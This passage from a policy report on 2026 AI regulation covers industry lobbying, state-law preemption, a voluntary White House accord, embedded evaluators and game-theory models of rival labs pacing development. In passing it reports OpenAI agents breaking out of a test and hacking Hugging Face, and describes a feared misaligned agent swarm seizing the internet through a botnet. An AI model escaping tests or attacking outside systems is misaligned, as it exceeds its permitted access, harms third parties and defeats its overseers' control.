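A campaign like that could still work by frightening other legislators, though nobody can count any bills they decided not to write as a result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI alone, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If that was the aim, it failed with Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation after the network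 spent over $2 million on him. Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million after protests by OpenAI employees.

The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the networks' advertisements usually avoided AI policy. They told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and Republicans that Trump had endorsed the candidate. Many voters therefore could not have known what the money was for, and neither network's wins show that voters supported its policy.

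Official filings also leave out a lot. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, and Public First took millions from donors it has not named. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, several times as much as both networks combined, though he had many reasons besides AI. Lobbying reports disclose even less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, but American companies have to list only the bills they lobbied on, not the side they took.

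### The attempt to stop state laws

Much of the industry's lobbying in Congress has been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said it "had Big Tech's money and lobbyists all over it". On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and Ted Cruz, its main supporter there, voted to remove it.

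Supporters tried again later that year and failed again. In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, including money for broadband, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The order exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. It cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it may discourage states that depend on the money from passing one. Six Democratic senators backed a bill to block the order, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases.

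There is a reasonable case for a single national law. A start-up with ten employees cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, gave that as a reason for the order. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislature. And a federal law could be stricter than any state's. But the 2025 ban would have suspended the state laws without replacing them, and by then the states had written most of the country's AI laws.

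The argument has since moved to what Congress would offer in exchange. By June 2026 OpenAI was promoting "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on existing state laws, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September senators of both parties discussed a bill that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable care and block states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The bill would also have let companies go to court if the government tried to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

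In November Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, was rewriting a bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The super PAC Leading the Future had supported him in his primary and called him a proven champion on AI, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported. That doesn't show the money changed his mind, because in January, well before the primary, he was already telling Congress that the federal government should set the limits first and leave the states free outside them.

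### A delay in Europe

Companies openly asked the EU to delay its AI Act. In June 2025, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Apple called for a pause. In July, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for two more years. They argued that the EU's rules were unclear, overlapped and would hurt Europe's ability to compete. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, partly because the technical standards were missing.

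The Commission refused within days, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties.

The executives had also asked to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which were due the following month, but those duties began on time. The EU delayed the rules for which its own standards were late, but not those that were more or less ready, which suggests the missing standards mattered at least as much as the lobbying. Most of the companies that signed the letter use AI but do not train frontier models, so they were not asking for help in the race described above.

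Still, the EU could have kept the date and held back fines until the standards existed. Instead, it chose the delay that companies had asked for, and some of the harm from that delay will fall on people whom automated systems wrongly reject for jobs or loans.

### A promise and a bill on the same day

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have required frontier developers to give a new federal safety board access to their models at least 45 days before release. Unanimous consent skips the usual vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported. Later that day the White House released the Accord, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside review.

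The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But House Speaker Mike Johnson promoted the industry's statement of principles that afternoon while declining to commit to any bill. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

Cruz did not give the Accord as his reason for objecting to Warner's bill, so it would be too simple to conclude that the Accord stopped it. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws. Requests like Warner's often fail, and sometimes serve mainly to make the other side object in public. Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy made a similar request for an AI "kill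 switch" bill, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it because he thought Congress should understand the technology first, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On 30 September, Senate Democrats also blocked a Republican bill on the energy costs of data centres, which the House had passed by 417 votes to 3, because it would have required state regulators only to consider its protections rather than adopt them. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* quotes their leader, Chuck Schumer: "They want it optional, which means zero." The bill got 57 votes, three short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate.

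David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, made the best short argument for voluntary promises. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that he wrote that companies can restrain themselves now if they believe their products are dangerous, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses show that he is partly right, but his argument leaves out what a company loses by holding back alone. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

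A promise can also lead to a law, because legislators can copy its text and companies find it awkward to oppose what they have already signed. Trump's order of 2 June was also voluntary, asking developers to submit models for government tests up to 30 days before release. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute instead. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they complained that the administration's ad hoc decisions made American models look unreliable to customers. On this point, commercial and safety concerns both favoured a statute.

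### Why would a company ask for rules?

Some AI developers support regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier developers before it passed in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported a fairly strong one in Illinois. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. Within a week, Altman, Amodei and Musk were seeking more government oversight, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

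Trump found this suspicious. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". They probably never have, but they have often called for rules they expected to withstand better than their rivals could. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its main competitors opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to catch up with Philip Morris.

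A more charitable explanation, based on the race models, is that a chief executive who fears both the technology and the competition should want a law because it would slow rivals too.

Critics reply that large companies want rules because small ones can't afford them. Suppose complying with a law costs $20 million a year, whatever a company's size. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate of $68 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Marc Andreessen made this charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he compared AI companies that ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He and Ben Horowitz, his partner at Andreessen Horowitz, put $116 million into the 2026 elections. They have an obvious interest in start-ups, but they also have a stake in OpenAI, so they would benefit from any protection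 the rules gave it. Hanley and Rao, writing from a different political direction, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

A company may also risk little by asking for strict rules if it expects Congress to do nothing. OpenAI argued for mandatory rules in the same year that its president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future's campaign against legislators who wanted them. This is not quite a contradiction, because Brockman's money is not OpenAI's and Leading the Future says that it wants a national framework too, but it does make OpenAI's request harder to take at face value.

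One way to tell these motives apart is to see whether a company still supports a bill after legislators exempt its small competitors. A company that mainly wants to keep rivals out should lose interest, while one that wants relief from the race should still support the bill as long as it binds the other leaders. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic still endorsed it, which counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted to keep rivals out. The threshold could still discourage a medium-sized challenger from growing past it, and slowing the race at all might require covering a small developer close to the frontier.

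A company's position on preemption is another test of why it supports regulation. A federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws alone would relieve competitive pressure, since every developer would have to meet it. A company that supports national rules only if they also cancel stricter state ones probably wants something else, such as lower costs or weaker rules. Trahan's rewritten bill would test OpenAI in particular, because the company has said it wants AI regulated only at the federal level.

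The amendments that companies send to legislators in private would be better evidence than any public statement, and a committee could ask for them. After a law takes effect, researchers could check whether the largest developers test for longer than before, and whether investors stop backing companies that are about to reach the threshold. There are too few frontier developers for the results to be conclusive. The two effects can occur together, because a rule that lets the leaders slow down safely may also keep them in the lead. Philip Morris's motives did not make the tobacco law bad for public health, but they were a good reason to read carefully the clauses it favored.

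### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. The party out of power usually gains in midterms, and voters who are angry about a nearby data centre do not necessarily support testing frontier models. But candidates now have less reason to think siding with the industry is safe. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the super PACs.

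The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and won with Public First's help. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Because states can legislate without the president, the state results may matter sooner than those in Congress.

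None of this has yet produced a federal law. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Senate Democrats will then need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages, which makes money more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand shortly before the election and says it will spend again in 2028.

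The Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

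## Can rival developers slow down together without being forced to?

Congress is unlikely to pass a law on frontier AI before 2027, so for now any slowdown depends on the companies. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint does far less good than a common rule, so the companies would have to slow down together voluntarily.

In most of the race models described earlier, each company chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. They found conditions in which self-interested rivals hold back without government involvement.

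### When rivals would hold back

Each firm in this model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far, measured in years of full-speed work. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If either goes above it, both face the same hazard rate, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when both advance.

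An example with invented numbers shows how this works. It leaves out the part of the paper's hazard that rises as firms move further above the threshold, and uses a fixed hazard λ instead. The discount rate *r* is 15% a year, racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year (α − β), and the threshold rises at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5). Two firms that start level at the threshold can keep exactly to it, and their profits then grow by 5% a year without risk. Or they can race. In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two courses are worth

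pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Pacing is worth 10 to each firm, while racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 2% a year and 6.7 at 10%, so both firms prefer to race at the lower hazard and to pace at the higher one. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 5%, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below 5%, no promise to pace can last, because either firm can get more than 10 by racing, whatever the other does.

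Above 5%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold, and its rival races no matter what. For each month the leader keeps to the threshold, it avoids a month of hazard but gives up half a month of progress, which would have raised its profit. It does better by racing unless λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. β doesn't affect this condition because the rival advances at the same speed either way. If α is 30% and β is 20%, which gives the same joint growth of 10%, this second cutoff is 15%.

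| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategy is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Only pacing |

Even in the last row, a firm that is level with its rival can't make anyone safer by slowing down alone, because the rival then sets the frontier. But a firm can no longer credibly plan to race in every situation, since whichever firm got ahead would want to slow down.

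The middle row is the assurance game again. Both firms prefer pacing, but both may still race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader waits at the threshold for its rival to catch up, and the rival then refuses to pace. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss to accept for finding out what a rival will do, but a company that is already sure what its rival will do won't accept it.

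The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if one breaks away, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard stays below the second cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Only the leader has to hold back at first. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, just as it would in the racing equilibrium, so outsiders can't tell from a follower's behaviour which equilibrium the firms are in.

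Firms that race for too long can also become unwilling to slow down. Models already in use stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far above the threshold face years of risk and slower growth before safety catches up. With a hazard of 10% in the example, two equally advanced firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 3.2 years. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they would have agreed to pace at an earlier stage.

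Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to agree, because they give up less speed. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%. Rapid growth makes agreement harder. If racing raised both firms' profits by 40% a year, and the discount rate were a little higher than that, the first cutoff would be 20%. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter of 2026, so the present boom is a bad time to expect voluntary restraint. Fiercer competition for the same customers raises α and β together, which raises the second cutoff but not the first, so the outcome depends on trust in more cases.

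Real companies may well be below the first cutoff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), one of Anthropic's own safety leads put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year, too little to make firms pace in the example. Including smaller disasters that would ruin the companies would raise the figure. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 4% a year they would rather race, despite a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to others. A slowdown that suits the companies could still be much less careful than the public would choose.

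### Models that rivals cannot see

The version described so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice, developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, so the paper adds a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unseen. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it never loses.

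With α at 30% and β at 20%, and the other numbers as before, the longest delay that pacing can survive is

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay before a rival finds out |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% | 12 months |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months, from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. In this example, a delay of that length would wreck an agreement only if the hazard were between 5% and about 5.3%.

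The model probably understates the problem, though, because hidden AI models in it earn nothing and endanger nobody until release. In practice, a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one faster, so its hidden lead may grow. Unreleased models can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and at least one other company.

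Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten or remove the delay. A firm could gain by inviting one, because its rival would then have less reason to suspect it. But both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. No real evaluator can measure that threshold, so two honest companies could disagree about whether one had gone too fast.

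### The calls for a slower pace

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July, all of them employees of companies building frontier models. By mid-September 1,386 people had signed. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed the statement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

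In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the signatories wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is modest, but two firms in the middle row of the table would need such tools to check what their rivals are doing. Altman expressed a similar view on a podcast, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

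On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) no longer made slowing down conditional: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

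Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, and studying them for this purpose would have been like trying "to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

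1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this needs government support, because competition law may stand in the way.
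3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Infobae objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that in Amodei's plan the slowing always depends on somebody else. That is a fair description of the plan, and it is what the theory predicts for a company in the middle row, which has good reason to make itself easy to watch before it slows down at all.

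*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other leaders replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

These replies varied widely in what they committed the companies to do. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-like access. Musk promised nothing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without slowing the race, since a company could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones. Hassabis made no specific promise. Berkowitz's account of the day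 includes no reply from Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, was further behind.

The government did not want to help. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump called the safety concerns a hoax and responded to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks wanted the companies to restrain themselves without waiting for a law, and wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

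### A standards body and an accord

In mid-September Business Today reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on an industry standards body, and that Altman had told employees it would have to be created without the US government leading the effort. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety.

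They may both be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Rivals can agree on how to test a model or report an incident without slowing down. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic was already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. An agreement on how quickly each company may improve its models is much more sensitive, both legally and commercially. Common tests could still help with such an agreement later, since companies can't agree to stay below a capability level that each measures differently.

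The White House then produced its own agreement, the Accord. Six company leaders signed it on 29 September: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

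The one-page Accord contains four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full. CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the commitments.

| Commitment | Date | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
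| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire and how they test |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | What to do about a failure |

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, and nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies promise to meet regularly to work out standards. It also doesn't limit speed, so a developer could meet all four commitments on time while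 doubling the pace of its research.

The companies can reply that the Accord was never meant as a slowdown. Zuckerberg said every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, which he called a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Accord also includes Meta and xAI, neither of which had promised to match Anthropic's evaluators. A company that has to pass an audit may take longer over a release, even if nobody has told it to slow down.

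But the Accord does little about hidden models. Under the fourth commitment, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. A rival would therefore not learn how far the company has got, which it needs to know before it can safely slow down.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

The embedded evaluators known to be in place are six METR employees at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that they had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's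 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

The agreement took some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Under the final terms, METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto those views, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

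No other evaluator has the same access to Anthropic as METR, which was alone in the top tier when the company announced the scheme, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) noted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

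OpenAI made the same promise in September, but it is less clear how far it has kept it. In December, thezvi praised both companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but wrote that they were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised. He did not accuse them of bad faith. Even a company with no scandal to hide has intellectual property to protect, so every request for access is burdensome and annoying.

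Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointing out that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

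The banking comparison has another weakness. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, and METR can only publish its findings. Publication may be enough for Fudenberg and Koh's purpose, which is to let a rival know quickly if a company speeds up. In November, METR publicly reported that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, though the company removed much of the evidence. A rival waiting to see what Anthropic did would have learned that it was speeding up, which was awkward news for anyone hoping for a slowdown.

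### Have the companies slowed down?

Anthropic has the best claim to have slowed down without being forced to. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps that the company had already taken on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

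Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But by Gan's estimate, falling six weeks behind two rivals would cut Anthropic's chance of winning the race only from 33% to about 31%. No regulator made Anthropic slow down, and no rival had agreed to do the same, so the decision partly answers the complaint that Anthropic would only slow down if everyone else did.

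The blog Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original date, nobody outside will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, before presenting the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's team may be able to check the dates, which would address part of the objection.

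The 14-day wait is easier to criticise. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, so by his own standard Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what is needed. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei has said that the company may lengthen the wait. The shorter period makes sense if he fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait at all, and it roughly indicates how cautious a developer thinks it can be when acting alone.

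Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company listed its shares. Amodei had said in the essay that progress would still seem fast, so these releases don't contradict it. But they do mean that the delays affected future products and not the models that brought in revenue before the listing.

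Other developers have done less to slow down by choice. Apart from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that is behind would keep releasing models even in the pacing equilibrium. But Google says its latest model ranks first on an index of coding agents, so it may no longer be behind, at least in coding. If it has caught up, its next training run will be better evidence of whether it will slow down by choice than these four releases are.

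Amodei thinks companies can influence each other without an agreement. When a candidate turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few of these conversations, he says, the companies become much more interested in the practice. He expects Anthropic's "race to the top" to work this way, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, partly because a company can still set an example from second place.

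Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slower race would benefit the leading company, which is a reason to distrust its proposals for other developers. It is less of a reason to dismiss the company's own delay, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model it is the leader's restraint that reduces the danger.

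So far the companies have matched each other much more readily on openness than on slowing down. Within hours, Altman promised to copy Anthropic's evaluators, but a developer that makes such a promise gives up some privacy and loses hardly any time. No rival is known to have answered Anthropic's six-week delay with a delay of its own. Amodei announced the delay only on 30 November, so it is early to expect one, but OpenAI and Google could already have read about it in the October prospectus.

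## Does competition law forbid an agreement to slow down?

Competition law gives developers a reason to match each other on openness more readily than on speed. Anthropic can decide on its own to let evaluators in or to delay its next model. But if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would delay, an American court might treat the agreement much like one between three cement makers to produce less cement. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI developers, but older cases give little reason to expect that it would be allowed.

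### When good reasons don't count

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so the Supreme Court takes it to mean only unreasonable restraints. In most cases judges apply the "rule of reason", which means they examine what an agreement does to a market and why the companies made it, then weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se". Courts consider these so likely to do harm that they condemn them without this inquiry, and companies can't defend them by showing that they meant well.

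The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because rivals would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. One counterargument is that the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams can't stage a contest without agreeing on some rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience of, and a safety pause for AI would be new to them.

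That argument would at most persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits the defences the developers could raise there. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not accept the defence that competition itself was the problem, and that argument should be made to Congress.

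The engineers' argument is very close to that of the race models, in which competition also leads to carelessness. A judge who follows the 1978 decision can't accept it as a defence, though economists may find it convincing. An unselfish aim doesn't help much either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, even if better pay would have meant better representation.

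### What rivals can do together

A company does not break section 1 by slowing down alone, or by deciding to slow down after seeing a rival do so, because the offence requires an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which each firm holds back only as long as the other does, could therefore be legal if the firms reached it just by watching each other.

Talking about a slowdown is riskier, even in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with a rival. The FTC did not claim that the rival had accepted, because its own statute allows it to pursue an invitation to collude even if no one accepts it.

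The table sorts the main kinds of cooperation by risk, based on Felstead's analysis and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What rivals do together | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
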